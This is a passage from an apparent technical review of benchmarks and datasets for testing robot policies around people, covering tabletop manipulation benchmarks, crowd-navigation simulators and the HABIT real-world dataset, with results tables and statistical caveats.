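ACT's advantage over π0 also depends on whether collisions are counted per episode or per completed task. π0 collided in about twice as many episodes as ACT but completed about twice as many tasks, so both had roughly one collision per completed task. SmolVLA had between three and four. Someone choosing a policy to complete a fixed number of tasks would therefore have little reason to prefer ACT over π0.

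Zhou and colleagues also classified the failures. Between 60% and 66% came from poor manipulation or from failing to recover after the person had changed something, and 22–27% came from collisions. The collision range doesn't fit ACT, which collided in 10.2% of episodes and failed in about 90%, so collisions can explain at most 11% of its failures. The classification may cover only some of the policies or episodes.

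### Policies that trained without people

All four policies in these tables trained on 300 demonstrations of each task, with people present, so their scores do not measure the effect of an unfamiliar person. The comparison of two versions of ACT described earlier does measure that effect. The table gives the success rates for each condition, in percent.

| Training data | No person | Contribution | Interruption | Co-presence |
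|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot only | 42 | 10 | 5 | 14 |
| With people | 41 | 18 | 8 | 19 |

The version trained without people lost 32 points under contribution, where the person did part of the work, 37 under interruption, where the person took an object away for a while, and 28 under co-presence. Training with people recovered 8, 3 and 5 of those points, respectively, so it helped most under contribution and least under interruption.

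In the co-presence task, ACT succeeded less than half as often as with nobody there, even when it had trained with people. This is puzzling because the goal is the same as in the robot-only task, and the no-intent expert's results show that the person rarely blocks a well-planned movement. The person's appearance in the images may disturb ACT's actions, or ACT's less precise movements may stray into the person more often than the expert's. The comparison can't separate these explanations.

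### The same tasks on a real arm

Zhou and colleagues repeated part of this comparison with a physical xArm robot and a real person. The robot's task was to put objects in a bin. In the contribution version, the person added an object to the bin, and in the interruption version, the person inspected or held an object the robot needed. The researchers trained every policy on simulated data and ran 30 trials per setting.

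The policy trained on robot-only data succeeded in 40% of trials without a person, 13% when the person contributed and 0% when the person interrupted. Training on simulated demonstrations with people raised success to 33% when the person contributed, but the robot still failed every time the person interrupted.

The gain is modest evidence because it amounts to about ten successes instead of four, and a difference at least this large would arise about one time in eight even if the two policies were equally good. The failures under interruption are stronger evidence, and they match the simulated results, in which training with people also helped least under interruption. Zhou and colleagues did not test co-presence on the real arm because they could not measure the distance between the robot and the person precisely enough.

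### RoboHD

RoboHD tests robots that move around a kitchen as well as using an arm. Chen and colleagues took 42 tasks from RoboCasa365 and built four scenes from each, one for every type of disturbance, which makes 168 scenes:

- Spatial: the person blocks the robot's route, for instance by mopping the floor.
- Object state: the person moves something the robot needs, such as the plate it is about to put food on.
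- Task state: the person changes part of the kitchen, for instance by closing the fridge.
- Perceptual: the person does unrelated work, such as chopping vegetables, within 1 m of the robot.

The disturbances don't make the tasks impossible, because the robot can always move out of the person's way. All the policies trained on RoboCasa365 data without the avatar, so RoboHD tests them in conditions they hadn't seen. GR00T N1.5, REKI-2B and Xiaomi-Robotics-1 are VLAs, and PatchWAM is a world-action model. The table gives success rates in percent.

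| Policy | No person | Spatial | Object state | Task state | Perceptual | All with person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5 | 10.1 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| REKI-2B | 37.5 | 9.5 | 11.9 | 14.3 | 19.0 | 13.7 |
| PatchWAM | 39.9 | 16.7 | 11.9 | 21.4 | 23.8 | 18.5 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 61.9 | 33.3 | 7.1 | 19.0 | 23.8 | 20.8 |

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 was by far the best policy in an empty kitchen, 22 points ahead of PatchWAM. With the person present, its lead shrank to about 2 points, or four episodes out of 168. Testing only without people would have greatly overstated its advantage around them.

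The policies also succeeded much less often in the perceptual scenes, in which the person leaves the robot's objects alone. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded in 23.8% of these scenes, compared with 61.9% of scenes without the person. The goal did not change, so the person's presence must have been enough to cause the drop.

Contact with the person could explain the whole fall in success rate from 61.9% to 20.8%. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 touched the person in 86 of the 168 scenes, but had only 69 fewer successes than in the empty kitchen. We don't know how many of those 86 episodes would have succeeded without the ban on contact. In 113 scenes, the person was placed within 0.9 m of a spot where the robot's base had stood during the task in an empty kitchen, so a robot that took its usual route would often pass very close to the person. Unlike HARP-Bench, RoboHD has no expert that ignores the person, so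 we can't tell how often the usual movements would have been safe.

### How quickly the robot can be stopped

Chen and colleagues built RoboHD to test TRIP, a system in which a general-purpose AI model, called the agent, supervises a robot policy. The agent starts the policy and writes a short monitoring program, called the tripwire. While the policy runs, the tripwire queries a small vision-language model for information such as where the person is, and combines the answers with distance readings. If it detects a problem, it halts the robot immediately, even in the middle of an action chunk, and only then reactivates the agent to decide what to do.

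The table compares TRIP with a turn-based version, in which the same agent chose how long the policy would run and did not intervene until that time was up. The results are for Xiaomi-Robotics-1.

| System | Success with the person (%) | Scenes with contact (of 168) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 20.8 | 86 |
| Turn-based agent | 31.0 | 66 |
| TRIP | 38.7 | 32 |

The two agents had nearly identical tools and instructions, so TRIP probably did better than the turn-based agent because it watched the person continuously. Replacing the agent with GPT-6 Astra did not improve the results. The success rate was 38.1%, and contact was somewhat more common.

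Caution can reduce contact but leave tasks unfinished. A simpler rule, a fixed tripwire, held the robot still whenever the person was within 0.6 m. With this rule, 86.0% of the scenes in Chen and colleagues' safety measure were free of contact, compared with 81.3% for TRIP, but success fell to 16.1%, below that of the policy alone. TRIP ended 71 of its 168 episodes with neither a contact nor a completed task.

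These simulated results leave out most of the reaction time because the simulator pauses its physics while the agent and the small vision-language model compute. On a real robot, Chen and colleagues found that a tripwire check took 0.24 seconds on average and a decision by the agent took 4.3 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 38 cm during the check and almost 7 m during the decision. Halting the robot before calling the agent avoids the longer delay. But if the tripwire reacts when a walking person is 60 cm away, the person covers more than half of that distance during the check, before the robot begins to brake.

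The trials on a real arm ran without pauses. The arm had to hang up a mug or a towel while a person blocked its path or temporarily took the object away. TRIP succeeded in 25 of 40 disturbed trials, compared with 5 for the turn-based agent and 1 for π0.5 alone. Without a disturbance, each system succeeded in 12 or 13 of 20 trials. The person was always one of the researchers and eventually put the object back, so the trials mainly show the value of stopping promptly and waiting.

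### HRIBench

HRIBench (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on coordination, such as whether the robot acts at the right moment and in the right order. In its 13 tasks, the simulated person plays one of three roles. An instructor shows the robot what to do, for example by pointing. A collaborator works with the robot, as in a handover. An intruder disrupts the task, and the robot should keep clear, ignore invalid interference and then recover. An earlier, unrelated *HRIBench* (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests how well vision-language models perceive people.

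A script describes each interaction as a series of acts, and each act has five parts:

a_t = (r_t, g_t, c_t, m_t, ρ_t)

Each script specifies the person's role, the goal, the constraints on timing and order, the range of human movements and the conditions for success. A language model drafts the scripts, and another model generates the human motion from text. Liu and colleagues generated 2,000 interactions and kept 786 after automatic checks and manual inspection. They discarded interactions in which, for instance, the person's body passed through an object.

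Besides success, the benchmark measures how long the robot takes and how much of that time it is idle. It also measures how well the robot synchronises its actions with the person's, how quickly it responds and whether it follows the required order. The safety measures cover collisions, contact with the person, recognition of contradictory instructions and recovery from disruptions. The benchmark only approximates contact, using labelled hand positions and distances to objects.

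Liu and colleagues trained three policies on 50 interactions per task and tested them on 10 new ones with different timing, movement and starting scenes. The next table gives success rates in percent and, in the last column, the range of the combined safety score, where 1 is best.

| Person's role | GR00T N1.5 | π0.5 | ACT | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructor | 53.3 | 53.3 | 43.3 | 0.98–0.99 |
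| Collaborator | 50.0 | 45.7 | 37.1 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Intruder | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.72–0.74 |

All three policies performed far worse when a simulated person entered the workspace, even though they had trained on such scenes. Liu and colleagues report that the policies often continued with their original plan after the person had disrupted it. Similarly, interruption was the hardest condition for π0 in HARP-Bench. The published success rates are consistent with 30 of these episodes per policy, so each policy probably succeeded three times, which is too few to compare them.

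Some of the other measures are not very informative. Every policy scored perfectly on order in the intruder tasks while failing nine times out of ten, and all three policies had the same order scores in every role. The lower safety score with intruders is also hard to interpret. It combines contact with the ability to recover, so it does not necessarily mean that the robots hit people more often.

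Liu and colleagues used a small real arm to test whether the simulated interactions are useful for training. They trained GR00T N1.5 on 20 real demonstrations for each of three tasks, with or without earlier training on matching simulated interactions. Adding the simulated data raised successes from 3 to 13 in 30 trials overall, and from 0 to 4 in 10 on the intruder task. HARP-Bench's simulated data had not helped with interruptions. The results may differ because the HRIBench policy also trained on real demonstrations. However, the gain may owe little to the simulated people, because the policy with simulated data also had more practice at the tasks, and the study did not compare it with a policy given an equal amount of robot-only simulation.

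### What each benchmark can test

The table compares the benchmarks as their developers have used them so far.

| Benchmark | Who or what controls the person | What it can test | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-Robot Gym | Recorded motion that waits for the robot | Close collaboration under a safety shield, including unseen recordings of a known task | Policies that act on camera images; collisions without a shield |
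| HumanTHOR | Real participants in virtual reality | Whether a robot that searches and sends messages helps people | Arm movements and contact |
| PARTNR | A language model or real participants | How a person and a robot divide household work | Safety of arm movements near the person |
| HARP-Bench | A script, timed partly by the robot's progress | Four effects of a person on tabletop tasks; the loss from training without people; collisions and distance | Contact force; people who adapt; robots that move around |
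| RoboHD | A script, timed by the robot's progress | How moving robots cope with a person absent from their training; contact | Contact force; people who adapt; an agent's thinking time |
| HRIBench | Generated motion that follows a script | Response to cues, timing and recovery from disruption | The loss from training without people; precise contact |

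## How are robots that move through groups of people tested?

Most tests of robots that move through groups of people, such as delivery robots and hospital carts, take place in simulated crowds. The results depend heavily on whether the simulated people react to the robot. In *Learning When to Adapt*, Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues (2026) tested a policy that reached its goal in 99.2% of episodes when people made way for it, but in only 59.5% when they did not.

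Researchers call this task social navigation or crowd navigation. The robot must get from one point to another, and it fails if it touches anyone or runs out of time. The policy usually receives the positions of nearby people and outputs a driving speed and direction. Many of these policies learn by trial and error in simulation instead of from demonstrations, so the simulated crowd affects the training as well as the test.

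### Three ways to simulate a crowd

One way to test these robots is to replay the recorded paths of real people. *SocNavBench* (Biswas, Wang and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark built from such recordings. The speeds and crossings are real, but the people follow their recorded paths whatever the robot does. If the robot stops to let someone pass, that person may walk through it, and the test counts a collision. Replay can also favour the robot. When a pedestrian shoots the video, people step around the camera holder, so a robot that takes the same route benefits from the room they made.

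Rule-based walkers compute their next movement from the current scene. Helbing and Molnár introduced the best-known set of rules in 1995, in *Social Force Model for Pedestrian Dynamics*. In its basic form, a walker's acceleration is

dv/dt = (v₀e − v)/τ + Σ f_people + Σ f_walls

The first term steers the walker's velocity v towards a preferred speed v₀ in the direction e of the goal, over roughly time τ. The other terms push the walker away from people and walls, more strongly at short range. According to *Self-Organization Phenomena in Pedestrian Crowds*, these terms represent a person's motivation to speed up, slow down or turn, rather than physical forces.

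The other common set of rules is optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA). Each walker works out which velocities would soon lead to a collision and picks a safe one close to its preferred velocity. When two walkers are on a collision course, each makes half of the correction needed to avoid the other. *A Hybrid Approach to Indoor Social Navigation* (2025) explains that simulators usually treat the robot as one more walker, so the simulated people cooperate with it by default. A tester can switch this off by leaving the robot out of the walkers' calculations.

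Learned walkers are simulated people controlled by a neural network, such as Trajectron++, trained on recorded paths. The network uses everyone's recent movement to predict where each person will go next, and the simulated people can react to the robot if its movement is also an input. But errors can compound from one prediction to the next, and if the recordings contain no robots, the simulated people will treat the robot like another pedestrian.

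### One corridor, three pedestrians

Suppose a robot and a person approach each other along the middle of a corridor, each at 1 m/s. Both have a radius of 0.3 m, so they collide if their centres come within 0.6 m. When the centres are 3 m apart, the robot starts to drift to its right at 0.3 m/s without slowing down. If the two move apart sideways at a combined speed *s*, the smallest distance between their centres is

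d = 3s / √(2² + s²)

where 2 is the speed, in m/s, at which they approach each other. If the person walks straight on, *s* is 0.3 and *d* is 0.45 m, so they collide. If the person also drifts to their own right at 0.3 m/s, *s* is 0.6 and *d* is 0.86 m, which leaves 26 cm between them. The table adds a person who reacts late and a robot that drifts twice as fast.

| What the person does | Closest distance, robot drifts at 0.3 m/s | Closest distance, robot drifts at 0.6 m/s |
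|---|---|---|
| Walks straight on | 0.45 m (collision) | 0.86 m |
| Drifts aside once the centres are 1.5 m apart | 0.65 m | 1.03 m |
| Drifts aside at the same time as the robot | 0.86 m | 1.23 m |

The slower-drifting robot fails when tested with a replayed person who walked straight on in the recording, but passes when tested with a cooperative person. A tester who used only cooperative people might even prefer this robot, because it strays less from its route.

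### The freezing-robot problem

A robot can't get through a dense crowd just by giving everyone more room. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) describes the freezing-robot problem, in which the robot's planning program classifies every way forward as unsafe once the scene is complex enough. The robot then stops or makes needless manoeuvres, even though a usable path typically exists.

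One cause is that the further ahead the program predicts, the larger the area in which each person might be, until these areas cover the whole passage. According to *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018), even perfect predictions would not solve the problem if the program has no model of how people and robots cooperate. For example, if two people walking side by side fill a corridor, a program that treats their paths as fixed will find no gap, although the pair would probably move apart for an approaching robot. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues made an early case for modelling this cooperation and tested the idea in 488 robot runs among real people.

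Collision counts don't measure freezing, so testers have to look for it in time-outs, delays and long detours. Simulated people who replay recorded movements never make room for the robot, which makes freezing more likely, while very cooperative simulated people can hide the problem.

### What the simulators offer

The table compares five widely used simulators.

| Simulator | How people move | Do they react to the robot? | Main use |
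|---|---|---|---|
| SocNavBench (2021) | Replayed recordings | No | Comparing methods on a fixed set of realistic scenes |
| SEAN 2.0 (2022) | Social forces | Yes | Finding the social situations in which a policy fails |
| Habitat 3.0 (2023) | Animated avatars, or real people controlling them | Depends on the script or the person | Finding and following someone in a home |
| HuNavSim 2.0 (2025) | Social forces combined with scripted behaviour | Yes, in several ways | Adding varied people to other simulators |
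| Arena 5.0 (2026) | HuNavSim or other social-force models | Yes | Comparing many navigation programs in generated buildings |

In *SEAN 2.0*, Tsoi, Xiang and colleagues (2022) wrote logical definitions of five situations, such as crossing a pedestrian's path or joining a group, so that the simulator could label them automatically. They also trained policies with three methods of choosing where the pedestrians go. The method that produced the most varied situations also produced the most successful policy, which is early evidence that the choice of simulated crowd affects what a policy learns.

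HuNavSim controls the people in four other simulators. *HuNavSim 2.0* (Escudero-Jiménez, Pérez-Higueras and colleagues, 2025) describes six ready-made reactions to a robot: regular, impassive, surprised, curious, scared and threatening. Users can also combine conditions and actions into longer behaviours, such as having a warehouse worker notice the robot, walk up to it and return to work. Random variation in the social-force settings keeps people from all moving alike.

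Navigation tests can also use the Habitat 3.0 avatars described earlier, which Puig and colleagues let participants control with a mouse, a keyboard or a virtual-reality headset. *Robots Ask the Way* (2026) adds several simulated people who use ORCA to avoid collisions but have a 25% chance of ignoring the robot for a whole episode. According to *LISN* (2025), such simulators typically let the robot and the people take turns, whereas a real robot must act while people keep moving.

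*Demonstrating Arena 5.0* (Shcherbyna, Kästner and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest version of a long-running platform. This version connects to Isaac Sim, which produces realistic camera images, and generates floor plans and furniture from a written description. Testers can request unusual scenes, such as children in a warehouse or people who run towards the robot. The realistic images require much more computing power. The platform can generate only three types of building, and the simulated people can make only movements for which an animation already exists.

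### Measuring the effect on people

According to Escudero-Jiménez and colleagues, researchers have not agreed on a standard set of measures. HuNavSim 2.0 offers 32 measures. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) names eight goals for social navigation, including safety, comfort, politeness and legibility (people can tell what the robot is about to do). Success, collision and time-out rates cover only some of these goals.

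Intrusion measures are distance measures like those described earlier, with thresholds based on people's personal space. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) reports how often the robot enters that space. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space*, count the seconds per episode that the robot spends in a person's "personal zone" (within 1.2 m) and "intimate zone" (within 0.45 m).

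Delay measures what the robot costs other people in time. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PopNavShift*, run each scene with and without the robot and compute, for each pedestrian *j*,

ΔT_j = T_j(with robot) − T_j(without robot)

If someone needs 12 seconds to cross a hall alone and 14 seconds with the robot there, the delay is 2 seconds. Tan and colleagues also average the longest tenth of the delays, because the overall average can be low even when a few people are delayed for a long time.

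These measures don't show how people feel about the robot, so testers ask participants to rate, for example, how comfortable they felt or how predictable the robot seemed. Simulated pedestrians can't give such ratings, but SEAN 2.0 can be connected to online surveys that collect them from real people.

### Training with one crowd and testing with another

Santjoko and colleagues put 20 simulated pedestrians, all using ORCA, in a 12 × 12 m space and ran 1,250 episodes per condition. Pedestrians in the reactive crowd avoided the robot and each other, those in the non-reactive crowd avoided only each other, and the mixed crowd had equal numbers of both kinds. The table gives success rates in percent and the average length of successful routes.

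| How the robot was controlled | Non-reactive crowd | Mixed crowd | Reactive crowd | Route in reactive crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained with non-reactive people | 97.2 | 98.6 | 100.0 | 16.2 m |
| Policy trained with reactive people | 59.5 | 82.4 | 99.2 | 10.7 m |
| Policy trained with five kinds of crowd | 91.9 | 96.7 | 99.5 | 13.9 m |
| Policy that estimates who is reacting | 95.5 | 96.1 | 99.3 | 11.0 m |
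| ORCA rules, no training | 66.4 | 83.7 | 93.1 | 15.4 m |

The policy trained with reactive people almost always succeeded in a reactive crowd and took the shortest route there. But it depended on people moving out of its way, and it collided in 40.5% of episodes in the non-reactive crowd. The policy trained with non-reactive people coped with every crowd, but its routes in the reactive crowd were about 50% longer. The robot that followed ORCA also did much worse when people ignored it, probably because ORCA leaves half of each correction to the other person.

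Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation*, varied how likely pedestrians were to react to a visible robot, running 500 episodes per setting with 20 pedestrians. When the average chance of a reaction fell from 70% to 30%, the success rate of ORCA fell from 97% to 78% and that of DS-RNN, an older learned policy, from 91% to 72%. Their own policy, H2INT, fell only from 99% to 94%. However, they had trained H2INT with people who became less and less responsive, so the least responsive crowd was not new to it.

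Both experiments changed only whether ORCA pedestrians took the robot into account, whereas Wang and colleagues changed the whole pedestrian model. They took 6,075 training episodes, each 20 seconds long, from videos filmed by people walking through cities. They trained the same policy with three kinds of pedestrians: replayed people, social-force walkers and Trajectron++ walkers. They tested it on 2,155 episodes from other cities, again with all three kinds. The last column of the table shows a further test in Arena, for which they trained each version longer. All figures are success rates in percent.

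| Trained with | Tested with replayed people | Tested with social-force walkers | Tested with Trajectron++ walkers | Tested in Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed people | 91.4 | 93.4 | 91.9 | 81.2 |
| Social-force walkers | 75.6 | 88.7 | 75.5 | 58.1 |
| Trajectron++ walkers | 90.0 | 93.3 | 91.3 | 70.0 |

The test with social-force walkers was the easiest for all three versions. The best and worst versions were less than 5 points apart in that test, compared with nearly 16 points with replayed people. The version trained with social-force walkers hit a pedestrian in 7.6% of episodes with those walkers and in 21.1% with replayed people.

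The policy trained with replayed people did better among social-force walkers than the policy trained with those walkers. It also did best in Arena, where pedestrians follow a social-force model and react to the robot. Wang and colleagues suggest that replay preserves real speeds, crossings and yielding that a model may smooth away. Another possible reason is that replayed people never yield to the robot, so the policy has to learn to avoid them. The results of Santjoko and colleagues fit this second explanation, since their policy trained with non-reactive people also coped well with reactive ones. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) likewise trains its policy in a simulator where it must dodge people instead of waiting for them to step aside.

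Replay can also bias the test. When Wang and colleagues had the simulated robot exactly follow the path of the person who filmed each video, the simulator counted a collision with a pedestrian in 21% of episodes. The people filming presumably did not bump into someone that often, so many of these collisions must come from errors in the reconstructed positions or from the robot's larger outline.

The Arena test covered 160 scenarios with up to 14 pedestrians. The policy trained on replay succeeded in 81.2% of them, compared with 75.0% for HEIGHT, the best of three existing policies. This difference of ten scenarios could be due to chance. The gap was larger with 10 to 14 pedestrians, where the replay-trained policy succeeded in 74.2% of scenarios and HEIGHT in 53.2%. All the policies received the pedestrians' exact positions from the simulator, so the test didn't show how mistakes in detecting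 people would affect them.

The Arena results also show that time spent close to people can be a misleading measure of intrusion. The policy trained with social-force walkers spent less time within 1.2 m of a person than the policy trained on replay (8.4 versus 10.6 seconds per episode), but it hit a pedestrian in more episodes (39.4% versus 13.8%). Any contact ended the episode, so a policy that collided early had less time to come close to people.

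### Larger crowds and different people

Even with a single pedestrian model, results depend on how many people there are and how they behave. *TASC* (2026) trained one policy with a varying number of pedestrians and another with exactly seven.

| Pedestrians in the test | Success, varied training (%) | Success, fixed training (%) | Hit a pedestrian, varied training (%) | Hit a pedestrian, fixed training (%) |
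|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 93.4 | 89.3 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 89.2 | 86.2 | 8.6 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 78.8 | 79.1 | 17.4 | 15.4 |

Varied training raised the success rate in the smaller crowds, of five and seven pedestrians, mainly because the robot hit walls less often. However, the policy with fixed training hit fewer pedestrians in every test. The comparison is tentative because the fixed version was trained only once.

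According to *TAGA* (2025), existing simulation benchmarks typically give all pedestrians the same preferred speed and never have them walk in groups, although real walking speeds vary and as many as 70% of people in a crowd may be walking with others.

Tan and colleagues tested whether the ranking of navigation programs depends on who is in the crowd. They compared three hand-written programs, not learned policies: one that avoids people at the last moment, one that pulls aside early and waits, and one that uses ORCA. To create different pedestrians, they gave a language model 600 fictional personal profiles and asked it how each person would respond to a robot in eight situations. A fixed formula converted the answers into settings such as walking speed, preferred distance and readiness to yield. They then ran each program with eight such populations in the same 312 scenes, for 7,488 runs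 in total.

One test added a deadline for the people in 202 of the profiles and changed nothing else. This reversed the order of two programs in 8.6% of comparisons based on the robot's travel time, but in 22.4% of those based on the average delay to pedestrians. Under a second model of pedestrian movement, used on a smaller set of scenes and populations, the rates were 2.4% and 35.2%. The program that gives the robot the shortest travel time in one crowd is therefore likely to do so in another, but the program that delays pedestrians least may change.

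The practical importance of these reversals is less clear. A reversal counts even when the two programs' pedestrian delays differ by only a few hundredths of a second, which nobody would notice. The profiles are also fictional, and Tan and colleagues did not compare the resulting movements with how real people of each kind move.

Policies that work from camera images still struggle with many everyday encounters. *SidewalkBench* (2026) tested several on simulated pavements with pedestrians who did not cooperate. The average success rate was 17.3% when a pedestrian approached from the front, 19.4% from the side and 3.8% when pedestrians were crossing. It was 30.6% with a simple obstruction but only 12.2% with a queue of people, which suggests that the policies often fail to recognise a group. Policies also have trouble stopping at the right moment. In *Beyond Isolation* (2026), human operators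 waited correctly in 81.8% of the periods when a pedestrian paused, whereas the policies typically abandoned the person they were meant to follow or drove too close.

### Comparing simulated people with real ones

Simulated people differ from real ones in their body movements as well as their paths. *NavIsaacLab* (2026) compared the walking animation built into Isaac Sim with AMASS, a large collection of recorded human movement, and found that the animation covered only about a third of the variety in the recordings. This difference matters most for policies that use camera images, since they may use a person's posture or stride to predict where they are going.

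Real reactions to a robot also seem harder to recognise than simulated ones. Santjoko and colleagues trained a program to judge from people's movements whether they were reacting to the robot. It was right 84.8% of the time in simulation. On recordings of real people near a moving robot, its average accuracy across people who avoided the robot and people who ignored it was 73.0%. Guessing would give 50%.

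Tests with real people are harder to repeat. *Ratatouille* (2025) notes that participants inevitably respond differently to the first robot policy they meet than to the last, which makes a fair comparison difficult. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by scripting five encounters and running each twice per method in both an indoor and an outdoor scene. A four-legged robot had to travel 8 to 10 m without hitting an obstacle or coming within 0.3 m of a person. The policy trained on replay succeeded in 19 of 20 trials, and the one trained with Trajectron++ walkers succeeded in 15. The two policies ranked in the same order in Arena, but a difference this large would arise nearly one time in five even if they were equally good. Wang and colleagues did not report real-world trials of the version trained with social-force walkers, for which the simulations predict the most collisions.

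## Do policies cope with real people they have not seen before?

Simulated people follow scripts, so tests with real people are needed to find out how a policy copes with someone whose build, clothes or habits differ from those of the people in its training data. Few such tests exist, and their results vary widely. In the most detailed one, π0.5's success rate fell from 76% to about 65% when the person wore unfamiliar colours or when people with different builds took over. In a smaller study, a robot that had learned from one person's pointing gestures succeeded in only 1 of 10 trials with someone else.

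### HABIT

HABIT, the dataset by Song and colleagues, contains 10,563 episodes in which an operator steers two robot arms by remote control while another person shares the table. The recordings total 164 hours and cover 60 tasks, 20 for each of the other person's three roles. A collaborator works directly with the robot, as in a handover. A coworker does a separate part of the job in the same space. A supervisor directs the robot, for instance by pointing.

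Song and colleagues used six of the tasks to test π0.5 and GR00T N1.6. They trained each policy on about 200 demonstrations per task with a person present. For the four tasks that a robot can do alone, they also trained versions on about 200 demonstrations without a person. They then tested each version in 20 trials per task with a real person.

Every step the robot performs must meet three criteria:

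- Manipulation: the robot handles the objects correctly.
- Workflow compliance: it acts in the right order, at the right time and on the right target.
- Human safety: it doesn't collide with the person or touch anything the person is holding.

A trial succeeds only if every step meets all three criteria, so a robot that dusts a shelf before the person has cleared it fails, even if it dusts the shelf well. The table gives π0.5's success rates after training with people.

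| Task | Person's role | What the robot must do | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table Serving | Collaborator | Lift the dishes from the tray the person approaches, so that the person can lay a napkin | 95 |
| Shelf Cleaning | Collaborator | Take a duster from the person and dust each shelf while the person holds its contents | 45 |
| Waste Sorting | Coworker | Sort cans while the person sorts bottles | 65 |
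| Box Packaging | Coworker | Pack one box while the person packs another | 85 |
| Donut Serving | Supervisor | Put the donut the person points to on a tray | 95 |
| Food Storage | Supervisor | Put bread in the container the person points to | 70 |

Training with people rather than without them helped both policies most in the coworker tasks, where it sharply reduced collisions. It made little difference in Donut Serving, where the instruction already identifies the donut to fetch by its position from the left. A high score in that task is therefore weak evidence that a policy can read gestures.

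In an early version of Waste Sorting, the operators stopped the arms when the person approached while recording, and the resulting policy often collided with the person. The policy learned to move away only after Song and colleagues told the operators to pull the arms back. The team therefore credits the gains to the whole recording procedure, not just the person's presence.

### Yielding and timing

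Song and colleagues also studied videos of the trials to measure how the robot responded to particular events. They used a different measure for each role:

- Yield rate (coworker tasks): whenever the person's arm enters the robot's workspace while the robot is acting, the robot should visibly retreat. The yield rate is the share of these conflicts in which it does so instead of colliding.
- Synchronisation lag (collaborator tasks): the time from the moment the person finishes a step until the robot reaches the target of its next step.
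- Gesture response time (supervisor tasks): the time from the start of the gesture until the robot reaches its next target.

The table gives the results for the policies trained with people, with the number of events in brackets.

| Measure | Task | π0.5 | GR00T N1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield rate | Waste Sorting | 100% (43) | 89% (47) |
| Yield rate | Box Packaging | 100% (49) | 95% (63) |
| Synchronisation lag | Shelf Cleaning | 2.5 s (52) | 4.4 s (31) |
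| Synchronisation lag | Table Serving | 4.6 s (79) | 7.6 s (31) |
| Gesture response time | Food Storage | 3.0 s (15) | 6.4 s (5) |
| Gesture response time | Donut Serving | 7.1 s (19) | 9.9 s (13) |

The yield rate measures how reliably a policy gives way to people, separately from whether it completes the task. π0.5 yielded in every conflict in Waste Sorting but failed 7 of 20 trials. The task doesn't require the robot and the person to act in any particular order, so those failures must have begun with errors in handling the cans. The yield rate also doesn't measure how close the arm came or how fast it was moving, so a perfect score doesn't show that the robot kept the separation distance that safety engineers would require.

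The two timings include the arm's travel to its target, so they are not reaction times. They also leave out many failures. Gesture response time covers only trials in which the policy followed the gesture and finished the task, so it includes only 5 of GR00T's 20 trials in Food Storage.

### New clothes, new bodies and a second person

To test unfamiliar clothing, Song and colleagues had the usual person wear two colours absent from the training data. π0.5's average success rate over the six tasks fell from 75.8% to 65.0%. To test unfamiliar body shapes, they used three people: one 162 cm tall and weighing 57 kg, one 180 cm and 77 kg, and one 170 cm and 120 kg. For each task, the training data included one of them and the other two took part in the test, where the success rate was 64.2%.

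Each condition had 120 trials, so these drops amount to 13 and 14 fewer successes, and either could be partly chance. For comparison, retraining π0.5 on the same recordings with blurred faces raised the total by four successes. That result also suggests that the policy doesn't rely on facial features.

Most of the additional failures were manipulation errors, while the robot's yielding and its coordination with the person were largely unaffected. It is unclear why a shirt's colour should affect how well a robot grasps a can, though purely visual changes also disrupted some policies in the static tests. The main exception to this pattern of manipulation errors was in the supervisor tasks, where the robot misread gestures more often when the person had an unfamiliar body shape. Each new body shape also belonged to a new person, so the cause could be how that person points rather than their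 build.

Pointing also caused failures in *Robotic Assistant* (An, Yang and Katzschmann, 2025), which trained a modified version of OpenVLA to pick up whichever of two cubes a person pointed to and hand it over. The policy responded correctly to the person in its training data, but with someone else it fell back on a fixed routine, as if it had received no command. It failed nine of ten trials, each time because it didn't recognise which cube the person meant. An and colleagues call this "trainer overfitting". They report no matching trials with the original person, so the size of the drop is unknown. HABIT's results may be milder partly because its instruction also names the target.

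Song and colleagues then tested Waste Sorting with two people side by side, although all the training data showed only one. π0.5 succeeded in 65% of trials, the same as with one person, and avoided a collision in 44 of 46 conflicts. Both collisions happened when the two people moved at once. Because the people were supposed to take turns, they moved simultaneously in only part of the test, so the collision rate for those moments must be higher than the overall 4%. A new backdrop behind the workspace had little effect. Success was unchanged in Waste Sorting and five percentage points lower in Food Storage.

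### A robot that waits for nobody

Policies trained only with people present can have the reverse problem and fail when no one is there. In Food Storage, such a policy did nothing useful in an empty workspace because it had learned not to move until it saw someone point, even though the instruction named the container.

Song and colleagues trained the policy to wait for the person to point. In their early recordings the person pointed straight after the instruction, and the policy trained on them began to move before it could see the gesture. They then varied the delay from 0 to 30 seconds. The new policy waited properly even when the person took four minutes to point, eight times the longest delay in its training data, but it did not cope when the person was absent.

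In Waste Sorting, the policy trained with people still completed most trials when alone, though it did somewhat worse than with a person present. A policy trained on demonstrations both with and without people had the highest success rate in both tasks, whether or not a person was present, although it trained for no more steps than the others. Because a policy trained with people can do worse without them, testers who want to know whether a robot can work around people should also test it with nobody there.

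### Why HABIT's people were easy to work with

About ten people, all employees of one institution, recorded the dataset in a single workspace. One person carried out all the trials under familiar conditions and followed a fixed plan that specified details such as which bottle to pick up first. A visitor might hesitate, point vaguely or reach for the robot's can.

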